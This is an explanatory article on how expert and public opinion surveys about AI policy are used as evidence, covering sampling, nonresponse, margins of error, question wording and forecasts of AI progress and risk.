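# Expert and public opinion surveys as evidence in AI governance research

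## What surveys are used to show about AI policy

Opinion surveys on AI governance ask experts or members of the public how governments and companies should develop, use and regulate artificial intelligence. Universities, polling firms, think tanks, national statistical offices and advocacy groups run them. Some surveys ask about AI in general, such as whether it will do more good than harm, and others ask about a particular rule or company practice. Legislators, campaigners and researchers cite the results when they argue about standards and law.

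In an April 2026 op-ed for the Wall Street Journal, *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, US senator Bernie Sanders reported that 74% of Americans think the government is not doing enough to regulate AI, 70% expect AI to lead to fewer jobs, and 65% oppose new data centers in their community. He then called on Congress to pass a bill halting the construction of new AI data centers nationwide until strong national safeguards are in place.

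The figures match those in Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 US adults. But Quinnipiac asked about a data center in the respondent's own community, not about a national halt. Interviewers also offered opponents three possible reasons, and 72% chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. Sanders also complained about electric bills and water use, but he wanted the moratorium to allow time for much broader aims, including AI safety, privacy and a fair division of the economic gains. A person could hold every majority opinion in the poll and still oppose the bill. Some people probably would, judging by the *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) from AIPI, an advocacy group that favors regulation. In that survey, support for banning local data centers fell from 57% to 38% when the pollsters offered standards as an alternative.

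### Three claims that a result may support

The simplest use of a survey is to describe what a group thinks. This requires respondents who resemble the group and questions that capture the opinion at issue. The evidence is stronger when pollsters ask about the actual proposal. For example, *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports a poll about a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). Even a perfect poll of this kind would show only that voters liked the bill as the pollsters described it.

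People often treat agreement among survey respondents as evidence that something is true, or that a policy would work. This assumes that agreement in this group is a reliable sign of the truth on this question. The assumption is more plausible when respondents know the subject, formed their opinions separately and have no shared stake in one answer. It can't hold for every group, because groups disagree. Eileen Yam, who directs science and society research at the Pew Research Center, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that 73% of the AI experts in Pew's surveys saw AI as having a positive impact on how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of the public. On the economy, the figures were 69% and 21%. Either one group is badly wrong or the two mean different things by a positive impact, and the percentages don't show which. Expertise is a reason to lean towards the experts, but as Yam pointed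 out, these experts study AI or work in the industry, and those who expected harm might have left.

Sanders's 70% has the same problem. It is good evidence that Americans expect job losses but weak evidence that the losses will happen. Only 56% expected them when Quinnipiac asked in April 2025. The rise may reflect what people have seen at work or read in the news, and an employment forecast should weigh these differently.

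Claims about legitimacy rest on the moral premise that policy ought to answer to the opinions of the people it affects, and that surveys are a fair way of hearing those opinions. *What do the public think about AI?* (2023), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, supports a version of the first part. It calls it vital to take people's perspectives into account, alongside expertise, if AI is to serve society in ways that are "legitimate, trustworthy and accountable". Few would dispute this, but it leaves open how much a majority should count against expert advice or a minority's rights. The second part is harder to defend. In Pew's survey, a third of the public said they were not sure whether AI would benefit or harm them personally, and Yam likened them to undecided voters. Quick answers from people who have barely considered a question provide only a weak mandate for policy.

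Political feasibility is a separate matter. The missing premise here is an empirical one, that opinions will turn into votes, pressure on legislators or willingness to comply. They may not if people care more about other things. In a poll by the magazine The Argument, a quarter of voters thought that AI could drive humanity extinct but did not rank it as an important issue, and only 6% of all voters put AI among their top two issues. A politician could ignore such worries at little political risk, at least until some event made them more pressing. Sanders said that Congress had not acted, despite the majorities in the polls, because the industry had spent more than $185 million to prevent it. Whether or not he is right, his explanation implies that majority support is not enough to pass a law.

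### The research and the 2025 review

Several of the surveys that AI governance researchers cite come from one loosely connected group of authors, many of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization. *Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019) reports the American public's attitudes to AI and its governance. Baobao Zhang and colleagues also surveyed machine learning researchers. *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports experts' opinions on what AGI labs should do. It uses "AGI labs" to mean companies that aim to build AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks, or that do similar research.

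By then many other organizations were polling on AI, and the results were hard to find and compare. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) tried to bring them together in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a GovAI review that covers mainly North America and Europe, with most attention to the United States and Britain. They also present the AI Survey Hub for Attitudes and Research Exchange (AI SHARE), a database developed by a group at Purdue University with collaborators elsewhere. It launched with 1,872 English-language survey items from 218 studies between 2014 and 2023. Of these studies, 189 are surveys of public opinion, and the rest include surveys of experts and of workers in particular industries. The review's summary of what people think draws on literature that the team acknowledge they chose without a systematic search. They used AI SHARE only to describe how researchers do their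 work.

In their review, Dreksler and colleagues see three uses for opinion research. It can help explain attitudes and behavior, for example by showing how people's sense of AI's risks relates to their politics. It can monitor how AI affects people's lives. It can also give people affected by AI a voice in how companies build it and governments regulate it, although the researchers warn that surveys have distinct limits as a form of participation. Several of them put the case more strongly a few months later in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025), writing that governance efforts that ignore what people think and feel risk losing both legitimacy and effectiveness.

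Monitoring seems the easiest of these uses to defend, since it relies on what respondents know first-hand and requires no expertise from them. Quinnipiac found that 51% of Americans had used AI tools to research topics they were curious about, up from 37% a year earlier. But people do not always know when they are using AI. A third of adults told Britain's Office for National Statistics (2023) that they could hardly ever or never recognise it. Asking people directly whether they use AI will therefore miss much of the AI that runs in the background, such as in product recommendations or email filters.

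The review describes the field as "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that it has no settled theory or methods. Most studies describe opinions without a model of how people form them or when they act on them. The work is scattered across several academic disciplines and many reports from think tanks, companies and pollsters. Researchers have no agreed ways to measure attitudes such as trust or concern, and have done little to test whether their questions measure them well. About 65% of the measures in AI SHARE are single questions, whereas psychologists often combine several to reduce noise. About 88% of the questions concern what people know or believe about AI, while only 4% concern emotions and 7% behavior.

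That last imbalance matters for arguments about feasibility, which depend on what people will do. Dreksler and colleagues caution that researchers cannot tell from someone's support for a use of AI whether that person will use it, and can tell little from someone's opposition about whether it will affect their political behavior.

### Samples and questions

Researchers begin with a target population, the group whose views they want to describe. For Quinnipiac this was all US adults. They then work from a sampling frame, the list of people they could invite. Quinnipiac's interviewers dialed random landline and cell phone numbers, so adults without a phone were outside the frame. Random dialing produces a probability sample, in which every member of the population has a known, non-zero chance of selection.

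Many pollsters use an opt-in panel instead, a pool of people who signed up to answer surveys, usually online and for payment. No one knows how likely a given adult was to join. Pollsters can set quotas or give some answers more weight to match the sample to the population on traits such as age and education, but panel members may still differ from everyone else in ways the pollsters did not measure. Researchers who survey experts commonly use a purposive sample, choosing respondents for their knowledge or role rather than at random.

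The response rate is the share of invited people who answer a survey. A low rate is a warning sign but does not prove there is a problem, because it distorts the results only if people who answer hold different views from those who do not. This distortion is called nonresponse bias.

Other errors come from the questions. A framing effect is a change in answers caused by presenting a question differently without changing its substance. Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content, so a survey containing only statements in favor of regulation will tend to overstate support for it. Researchers measure such effects with survey experiments, in which they give randomly chosen groups different versions of a question and compare the answers.

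### The margin of error

News reports usually give one figure for a poll's accuracy, the margin of error. For a simple random sample the formula is

MoE = z × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here n is the number of respondents and p is the proportion who gave a certain answer. The value of z depends on how confident the pollster wants to be, and by convention it is 1.96, for a confidence level of 95%. Pollsters generally set p at 0.5, which gives the largest possible margin. With 1,000 respondents:

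MoE = 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) = 1.96 × 0.0158 ≈ 0.031

That is about 3 percentage points either way. If pollsters drew many such samples and put an interval of this width around each result, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true figure for the population. The margin shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many people.

Real polls are less precise than the simple formula implies. The formula gives a margin of error of 2.6 points for Quinnipiac's poll of 1,397 adults, but the university reported 3.3 because it included the design effect, the precision lost through weighting and other departures from simple random sampling. The poll was about as precise as a simple random sample of 880. The margin for the 800 employed adults in the poll was 4.3 points. Comparisons between polls are even less certain because chance affects both. The share of Americans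 who thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026. If the earlier poll was about as precise as the later one, chance alone could produce a gap of more than 4 points. The rise is therefore probably real, but it is only just outside the range of chance, while the 14-point rise in the share expecting fewer jobs is far outside it.

The margin of error covers only random sampling error. It doesn't account for people missing from the sampling frame, nonresponse bias, slanted questions or careless answers. Fox News attached a note to a recent AI poll warning that question wording and order can influence results in addition to the 3-point sampling error. These other errors can be larger than the sampling error. Dreksler and colleagues cite an Ipsos poll that asked about a political candidate who did not exist, and 12% of respondents claimed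 to know a great deal or a fair amount about the person. Polling ten times as many people would shrink the margin of error, but roughly 12% would still make that claim.

The margin-of-error formula assumes a random sample, so it does not strictly apply to most AI surveys. Among the 112 studies in AI SHARE for which the review gives a breakdown, 18% used probability samples, 39% recruited online and used quotas or adjustments to make the sample more representative, and 43% recruited online and did neither.

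### What a headline leaves out

Results from a sound survey can also mislead. Dreksler and colleagues illustrate this with a 2023 survey in which the Office for National Statistics asked British adults about the risks and benefits of AI. A reader told only that 28% saw more risks than benefits may conclude that few people are pessimistic. A reader also told that 14% saw more benefits than risks would see that pessimists outnumber optimists two to one. Neither reader would know that the most common answer, given by 43%, was that the risks and benefits are equal.

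| Answer | Share of adults in Great Britain |
|---|---|
| More benefits than risks | 14% |
| Equal benefits and risks | 43% |
| More risks than benefits | 28% |
| Don't know | 16% |

The statistics office led its own summary of the question with the two-to-one comparison, though it gave the 43% in the same sentence. Neither that sentence nor the review's example includes the 16% who did not know, a larger group than the optimists. Depending on which side they added the 43% to, an advocate for strict rules could report that 71% of adults think the risks are at least as great as the benefits, and an AI company could report, just as accurately, that 57% think the benefits are at least as great as the risks.

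The large middle group appeared again in November, when the Office for National Statistics' *Public opinions and social trends, Great Britain* (2023) reported that 46% saw equal benefits and risks and 26% saw more risks. But in another British survey, from October 2023, which the review also lists, 48% saw more risks and 38% saw more benefits, leaving at most 14% for every other answer. Opinion is unlikely to have swung so far and back within weeks. More probably, the two surveys differed in how easily they let people choose a middle answer, which a reader can check only by looking at the questionnaires.

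Sanders's main figure holds up better under the same check. 74% thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, 13% thought it was doing enough, and 13% gave no opinion, so the figure doesn't leave out a large group. Opinion on jobs was also lopsided, with 7% expecting more jobs and 18% expecting little difference. But the op-ed did not mention Quinnipiac's finding that 69% of employed Americans were not so concerned, or not concerned at all, about AI making their own jobs obsolete.

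## Choosing whom to ask, and who does not answer

Quinnipiac could dial random numbers because almost every American adult has a phone. No one keeps a comparable list of AI experts, and researchers haven't agreed on who would belong on it, so those who survey experts must build their own sampling frame. They can pick people by hand, use the authors and speakers from major conferences, or invite anyone interested to take part.

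### Building a list of experts

Hand-picking respondents makes sense when few people know much about a subject, and Schuett and colleagues did this in 2023. The danger is that researchers mostly know people who share their interests. Müller and Bostrom (2016) faced a version of this problem in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, which surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013. Two groups had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom organized or hosted, one on the philosophy and theory of AI and one on artificial general intelligence (AGI). The other two were a Greek association of AI researchers and 100 of the most cited authors in the field. The response rate was 65% among the AGI conference-goers and 10% in the Greek association, and Müller and Bostrom point out that the conference-goers knew who was asking.

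The AGI group made up 20% of the people invited but 42% of the responses. Its members were also the most worried, giving on average a 24% chance that human-level AI would turn out extremely badly for humanity, compared with 8% among the most cited authors and 6% in the Greek association. The average for all respondents was 18%. Weighting each group by the number of people invited would have lowered it to about 12%.

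Most of the people Field (2025) emailed for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* were authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Field added about 100 PhD students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and AI safety researchers from a Cambridge fellowship program to which Field belonged. Field asked respondents, on a scale from 1 to 5, whether people overstate catastrophic risks from AI. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. A gap that wide probably reflects a real difference in outlook, but there were at most ten safety researchers, and most came from the one fellowship. Any overall figure for "AI experts" also depends on how many safety researchers Field invited.

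Surveying everyone who published at a conference removes discretion over whom to ask. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, emailed researchers with papers at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 17% completed at least part of the survey. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, give a rate of 20% for the same survey because they count separately a group recontacted from a 2016 survey. After removing people who skipped the forecasting questions or gave unusable answers, they had 296 forecasts, from 11% of the 2,652 newly contacted researchers.

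Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2025, drew its experts from 21 conferences, including trade shows and meetings on ethics and government policy. The first invitations, in August 2024, brought very few replies. Pew waited for the academic year to begin, rewrote the invitation, and offered a $25 gift card after testing the idea on 400 people.

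| Survey | Sampling frame | Answered | Response rate | Largely missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | Two conferences, a Greek association, 100 top-cited authors | 170 of 549 | 31% | Most technical researchers outside Greece and the top 100 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Authors at two machine learning conferences | 524 of 3,030 | 17% | Product-focused industry researchers; experts in law and policy |
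| Pew Research Center | US-based authors and speakers at 21 conferences | 1,013 of 7,933 | 13% | Experts abroad; people who neither publish nor speak at conferences |
| Field | NeurIPS authors, PhD students, personal contacts, one fellowship | 111 of 1,090 | 10% | Experts outside machine learning; most safety researchers outside the fellowship |

Pew had no reliable figures on the makeup of the AI profession in the United States, so it could not adjust its sample to match. It described the results as representative only of the experts who responded, but it also published a margin of error of 3.1 points. The simple formula gives that figure for a random sample of 1,013, but Pew had invited everyone on its list whose email address it could find rather than drawing a random sample. The main uncertainty was how the 87% who did not take part would have answered.

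An open call has no list of invitees. If it offers payment, it may attract people who have nothing to do with the subject. NORC's *Fraudulent respondents and bots in nonprobability surveys* (2026), a literature review, cites a survey of US beekeepers in which 4% of 2,622 responses were legitimate.

Honest volunteers can be just as unrepresentative. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk by Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Of about 180 people there, 129 answered before the talk, a response rate of 72%. Among the 89 who answered both before and after, the median estimate before the talk was about a 50% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The median among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 was 5%.

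Kestin and Soares give several reasons not to compare these figures directly. The Harvard audience was a different kind of group from AI researchers and had chosen to attend an event with an alarming title. Audience members had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which may have raised their estimates. They chose from seven ranges, whereas the researchers could enter any number. More than two years of AI progress also separated the surveys. Finally, people who expected AI to be dangerous may have chosen not to become AI researchers, which may also have affected Pew's sample of experts.

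A question asked with identical wording in earlier surveys gives a better idea of the effect of self-selection. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In the earlier surveys, 70% of US voters and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates had agreed. Opinion may have moved in the meantime, but probably not by 50 points. The 72% response rate did not prevent this bias, because people selected themselves when they decided whether to come.

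### How much nonresponse could matter

Suppose a share r of the people invited answer a survey, and a share p of those who answer agree with a proposal. The respondents who agree then make up rp of everyone invited. The remaining 1 − r might all disagree or all agree. Agreement among everyone invited, A, must therefore lie in this range:

rp ≤ A ≤ rp + (1 − r)

If 15% of those invited answer and half of them agree, true agreement among everyone invited could be anywhere from 7.5% if no nonrespondents agree (0.15 × 0.5) to 92.5% if they all do (0.075 + 0.85). The width of this range always equals the share who did not answer, so inviting more people does not narrow it unless a larger share of them answer.

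In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, 68% of respondents wanted AI safety to have a higher priority. The response rate was 17%, so without assumptions about the people who didn't respond, the share of everyone invited who held this view could be anywhere from about 12% to 95%. Showing that a majority held it, again without such assumptions, would have required a response rate of about 74%.

These limits are worst cases, because they require all the non-respondents to agree with each other on a question that divides the respondents. Many people ignore a survey because they are busy or never see the email, which may have little to do with their views on AI. The error in the result equals (1 − r) times the difference in agreement between respondents and non-respondents. In the first example, if agreement among non-respondents was between 40% and 60%, agreement among everyone invited was between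 41.5% and 58.5%, but an assumption like that is difficult to justify.

One way to check for non-response bias is to compare respondents with non-respondents on publicly known traits. Zhang and colleagues found that respondents had lower h-indexes, a measure of how much a researcher publishes and how often others cite the work, and were more likely to work in academia. They saw no sign of a worrying bias. This is somewhat reassuring, but the two groups could still differ in their opinions about AI, which the comparison did not cover.

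Differences in background between respondents and non-respondents can still bias a survey if background is linked to opinion. Among the people recontacted from the 2016 survey, 29% of non-respondents had undergraduate degrees from Asia, compared with 14% of respondents. In the main 2019 sample, Zhang and colleagues found that researchers with Asian degrees expected human-level AI much sooner than those with North American degrees. A sample with too few researchers with Asian degrees would make the average forecast too late. But when the team considered several traits together, none significantly predicted who had answered, so the imbalance may have been due to chance.

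Researchers can also follow up with people who did not answer. Müller and Bostrom worried that people who thought human-level AI unlikely, or a confused idea, would ignore their questionnaire, so they picked 28 non-respondents at random from the philosophy conference and the top-cited authors and pressed them by personal email. Three replied. The two top-cited authors expected human-level AI earlier than their group's average, and the philosophy participant's answers were mixed. Müller and Bostrom concluded that they had found no support for their worry, but warned that the sample was too small for confidence. It was also a poor test because the other 25 still did not reply, and anyone whom a personal email could persuade to answer may have had no strong objection to begin with.

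The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longtime critic of AI research, refused to take part in the survey. "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire," he wrote, adding that talk of imminent superintelligence was misguided. He rejected the exercise itself, even though the form let respondents answer that human-level AI would never arrive. Unlike someone who was merely busy, he didn't respond because of the opinion that the survey was meant to measure. The paper appeared on the preprint server arXiv only in 2025, so readers may mistake these answers from 2012 and 2013 for current opinion.

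### Random samples and volunteers from the public

Surveys of the public have nonresponse too, even when they start from a random sample. Pew recruits its American Trends Panel by mailing letters to randomly chosen home addresses. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 87% of the panel members invited to one survey completed it. But the cumulative response rate, which also counts people who declined to join the panel or later left it, was 3%. At that rate, if respondents split evenly on a question, the share of the full sample holding either view could be anywhere from 1.5% to 98.5%, depending on the views of the people who didn't respond.

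The best reason to trust such a panel anyway is that its errors seem smaller than those of opt-in polls. In December 2023, an opt-in poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* reports that when Pew asked its own panel the same question, in the same words, a month later, only 3% of adults under 30 agreed. In the opt-in poll, 48% of young adults wanted abortion to be always illegal or legal only in special circumstances, compared with 23% in Pew's panel.

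Pew blames "bogus respondents", people who click through surveys for the reward without trying to answer truthfully. In an earlier opt-in survey, 12% of adults under 30 said they had a license to operate a nuclear submarine. Bogus respondents tend to say yes, which distorts estimates of rare opinions most. Suppose they are 18% of a sample and all agree with a statement. If 3% of genuine respondents agree, the poll will show about 20% agreement, nearly seven times the true share. If half of genuine respondents agree, it will show 59%, which is wrong but much less misleading.

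Opt-in polls are therefore more useful for some questions than for others. In a Pew Research Center *Q&A*, Courtney Kennedy, the center's vice president of methods and innovation, acknowledges that opt-in polls can match probability polls on the opinions of all adults, such as presidential approval. By the same reasoning, a large majority for regulating AI in an opt-in poll is probably real. A surprising result about young people, or about a small minority who support violence against AI companies, would need a probability sample to be credible. Some researchers are stricter. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, left out opt-in polls altogether and still found five recent surveys to compare.

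Many pollsters try to correct unrepresentative samples by weighting. They divide a group's share of the population by its share of the sample, and count each member's answers that many times. If adults under 30 are 20% of the population but 10% of the sample, each of them counts twice. The adjustment of Müller and Bostrom's average from 18% to 12% was a simple case of weighting. It corrected for the excess of AGI conference-goers, but it also gave 26 Greek researchers almost half of the total weight, on the assumption that they thought like the 224 colleagues who had not replied.

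Weighting works when, within each group, the people who answer resemble those who don't. It fails if, for example, people who enjoy using AI are more willing to take a survey about it than others of the same age and education. It also cannot correct for lies, and it amplifies the answers of bogus respondents who claim to belong to a group that is scarce in the sample. The studies in AI SHARE that adjusted their online samples are therefore probably better than those that did not, but they are not equivalent to the minority that used probability samples.

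### Answers written by AI

Language models have made it easier to fake survey responses, but how often this happens is unclear. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, analyzed an opt-in survey of 11,114 adults from November 2024. Of these respondents, 18% claimed at least one thing that was almost certainly false, such as having visited the International Space Station, but only about 1% gave a written answer that was probably written by AI. Mercer notes that these answers were easy to spot and that subtler ones may have escaped notice. AI agents have improved greatly since 2024, so the share may now be far higher.

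Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that could complete surveys by itself and concluded that researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer comes from a person. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that this shows only what an agent can do once someone gives it a survey link. To contaminate a panel, it would also have to open an account, build up a credible history and get past the panel company's checks. One of the five authors works for Prolific, a company that recruits survey respondents, and another used to advise it, but their distinction is fair. However, undetected agents would not leave the kind of evidence that Rothschild and colleagues ask for, so the lack of such evidence is only mildly reassuring.

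Detecting AI-generated survey answers is also getting harder. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) compared human answers to three real surveys with answers from several language models. Existing detectors easily caught simple uses of AI, but did little better than guessing when an agent took on the persona of a particular respondent throughout a survey. A method that combined clues from the agents' overall pattern of answers worked better, though targeted instructions can hide any single clue. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) recommends recording keystrokes, which may reveal pasted text.

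Screening for fake respondents can make a sample worse. Mercer tried keeping only people whose names and addresses matched voter records. The share who answered yes to at least 10 of 15 unrelated questions, a sign of bogus responding, rose from 7% to 12%. Many honest people had refused to give their details, while some bogus respondents had supplied details that matched a real voter.

Random recruitment removes most of the incentive to cheat. In Pew Research Center's example, someone with five fake accounts, each completing 200 one-dollar surveys a day, could earn $30,000 a month from opt-in panels. A member of Pew's panel takes fewer than two surveys a month, at an average of $11 each. Members could still ask a chatbot for their answers, but only for those few surveys.

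### Who gets surveyed about AI

A technically sound sample may still come from too narrow a population. In *Surveys Considered Harmful?*, Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024) reviewed 44 papers reporting public surveys on AI. Fourteen claimed representative samples, but the reviewers thought they used the term so inconsistently that they created an "illusion of representation". Only six papers had authors from the Global South, and 11 had no author from the country they studied. The reviewers were equally critical of their own pilot survey. They had recruited all 282 participants, from six countries, through Prolific and questioned them only in English, and they noted that they could have advertised the survey as covering six continents.

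Tahaei and colleagues searched computing conferences and two journals, mostly for papers from 2022 to early 2024, and did not include pollsters such as Pew and Gallup. Their complaints about missing details on recruitment and payment therefore don't apply to all surveys that politicians cite. Their complaint about geography has wider support. Dreksler and colleagues also describe the Global South as starkly underrepresented in AI surveys, and they report that people in China and India are often more positive about AI than people in the United States and Britain. A survey of Americans is therefore weak evidence of what "the public" wants from an international agreement, even if its sample is good.

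Tahaei and colleagues also argue that surveys give people little power. Respondents usually have no say in the questions or in how the answers are used, and many never see the results. Tahaei and colleagues prefer methods such as committees and partnerships, in which members of the public help make decisions.

These methods give participants more influence, but only a few people can take part, and volunteers may differ from everyone else as much as the Harvard audience did. A random sample can include people who would never attend a meeting about AI, and can show when the people at the meeting are unusual. Tahaei and colleagues say they do not want to discourage surveys entirely. One of their suggestions, that members of affected communities help choose the topics and wording, would also work with a random sample. Of the 44 papers, 38 did not report even testing the study materials before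 data collection began.

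## How the wording of a question changes the answer

Zhang and Dafoe ran several survey experiments on wording for their 2019 report on American attitudes to AI. The polling company YouGov interviewed 2,387 people for them in 2018, then selected 2,000 who together resembled the adult population in gender, age, race and education.

In *General attitudes toward AI*, a chapter of their report, Zhang and Dafoe asked Americans whether they agreed with a statement from Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey, that robots and AI "are technologies that require careful management". Each respondent saw a version about AI, robots, or both. Overall, 82% agreed and 6% disagreed, and the differences between the versions were too small to distinguish from chance. The label might matter more in a question that divides people, since it is easy to agree that a powerful technology needs careful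 management, whatever it is called.

In another experiment, Zhang and Dafoe randomly assigned each person one of four terms ("AI", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics") and asked them to tick every technology on a list of 10 that used it. Among people given "AI", 64% ticked social robots, compared with only 62% of those given "robotics", although a social robot uses robotics by definition. Many people were evidently not reading closely, and those who spent too little or too much time on the survey were more likely to leave boxes blank. Because a blank box can mean "no", "don't know" or "didn't look", the finding that most people thought Google Search did not use AI probably overstates their ignorance.

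The answer scale can also affect results. Zhang and Dafoe asked people how likely 15 global risks were to occur within 10 years, defining a global risk as one that could significantly harm at least a tenth of the world's population. Taken literally, the average answers implied that about eight of the risks would occur. Zhang and Dafoe suggest people may have clustered around the middle option, 40–60%. The ranking of the risks, with AI near the bottom, is more believable than the percentages.

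### Framing in researchers' forecasts

Technical expertise does not protect people from framing effects. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences or journals. One question asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which the survey called "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI).

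Half the respondents estimated the chance of HLMI within fixed numbers of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. The other half estimated how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The researchers fitted a smooth curve of probability over time to each person's three answers, then averaged the curves. The average reached 50% after 34 years (about 2057) when the question fixed the years, but after 17 years (about 2040) when it fixed the probabilities. The average chance of HLMI within 20 years was therefore below 50% with the first wording and above 50% with the second.

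The two versions asked for the same information, and each respondent saw one at random, so the difference in their answers is a clear framing effect. Grace and colleagues did not know which version was more accurate and gave them equal weight. The survey's best-known result, a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, depends partly on that choice.

Another comparison produced an even larger gap. Some respondents gave dates for the "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. In all three surveys, researchers put this more than 60 years later than the date when machines could do every task, though it is hard to see which occupation such machines couldn't do.

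| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

This gap is harder to interpret because the questions differed in several ways, and no one knows how much of it comes from the word "occupation" alone. Before answering about full automation, respondents had to estimate when four specific jobs, including surgeon, would be automated, and name a job that would be among the last to go. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. In a 2024 preprint of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues add that some respondents may have thought about when employers would adopt the machines, although they were told not to.

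Readers can miss such differences when a later work misquotes a definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites the 69-year gap but defines HLMI as the ability to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That is Müller and Bostrom's definition, which is much easier to meet than the one Grace and colleagues used, so it makes the gap look more reasonable than it was. Zhang and colleagues also changed the definition of HLMI for their 2019 survey of researchers, so AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) warns that much of their data is not directly comparable.

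Grace and colleagues also tried three wordings of a question about human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5% when the question gave "future AI advances" as the cause, and 10% when it gave human inability to control advanced AI. The second question describes only one way AI could cause the outcome, so its probability should be no higher. Perhaps naming a more specific cause made the outcome easier to imagine. The doubling exaggerates the effect, because people tend to answer in round numbers. The averages were closer, at 16.2% and 19.4%, though chance alone would rarely produce even that gap. The third wording, which added a limit of 100 years to the first, also had a median of 5%.

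Some wording changes made no detectable difference. When Grace and colleagues asked how much society should prioritize AI safety research, respondents whose list of examples included work on bias gave nearly the same answers as the rest.

An experiment by Karger and colleagues found a much larger effect. College graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that were nearly a million times lower when they first saw the odds of other rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads its survey of researchers, replies that someone who meant one in a million would enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. This is a good reason to doubt that the researchers merely rounded up tiny numbers. Seeing other odds might still have changed their minds, although those who had thought most about AI's impact gave similar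 or somewhat higher estimates.

The forecast dates from 2023 are now mainly of historical interest. Respondents then expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in December 2024, and Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that their median date for such a solution was about 2054. Todd adds that AI seems to have solved one of the prize problems in September 2026, about 28 years earlier. That error would be larger than the 17-year gap between the two ways of asking about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), so a forecast can be far off even if rewording the question doesn't change it.

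The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median expert date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence, if it arrives before 2100. The difference between this date and the earlier forecast of 2047 is poor evidence of whether experts have changed their minds, because the questions were different. The institute's definition covered only non-physical work, and it asked when most members of its panel would agree that such AI existed.

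### Choosing a question format

Only 11% of the items in AI SHARE, the database that Dreksler and colleagues describe, offer "don't know" as an answer. Without that option, people who have no opinion must skip the question or pick another answer. Differences in how many people give no opinion can also distort comparisons between groups. Among people who gave an opinion, about 93% in both the US and the EU agreed that AI needs careful management. Among all respondents, agreement was 82% in the US and averaged 88% in the EU, because 12% of Americans neither agreed nor disagreed, compared with 5% of Europeans.

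Offering a middle answer also changes the results. When Zhang and Dafoe asked about support for developing AI, 41% were in favor, 22% were against and 28% chose neither. They compare this with a survey by Northeastern University and Gallup in which 77% expected AI to have a positive effect on life and work and 23% a negative one. Those figures add up to 100%, which leaves no room for a neutral answer. The two surveys asked different questions, but anyone who saw only the 41% and the 77% could easily mistake the effect of the answer format for a difference in opinion.

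Agree-disagree statements, such as "AI needs careful management", are prone to acquiescence, which is the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. A pollster can check for this by giving half the sample the opposite statement. Suppose 82% of one half agree that AI needs careful management and 30% of the other half agree that it doesn't. These add up to 112%, so if the two halves are alike, at least 12% of people would agree with both statements.

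Researchers can reduce the effect of any one question by averaging several into an index. A respondent's average score, x̄, has three parts:

x̄ = t + s + ē

Here t is the person's attitude, s is any slant that the questions share, and ē is the average of the quirks of the individual questions. Averaging k questions divides the variance of those quirks by k if they are independent and similar in size, but it doesn't change s.

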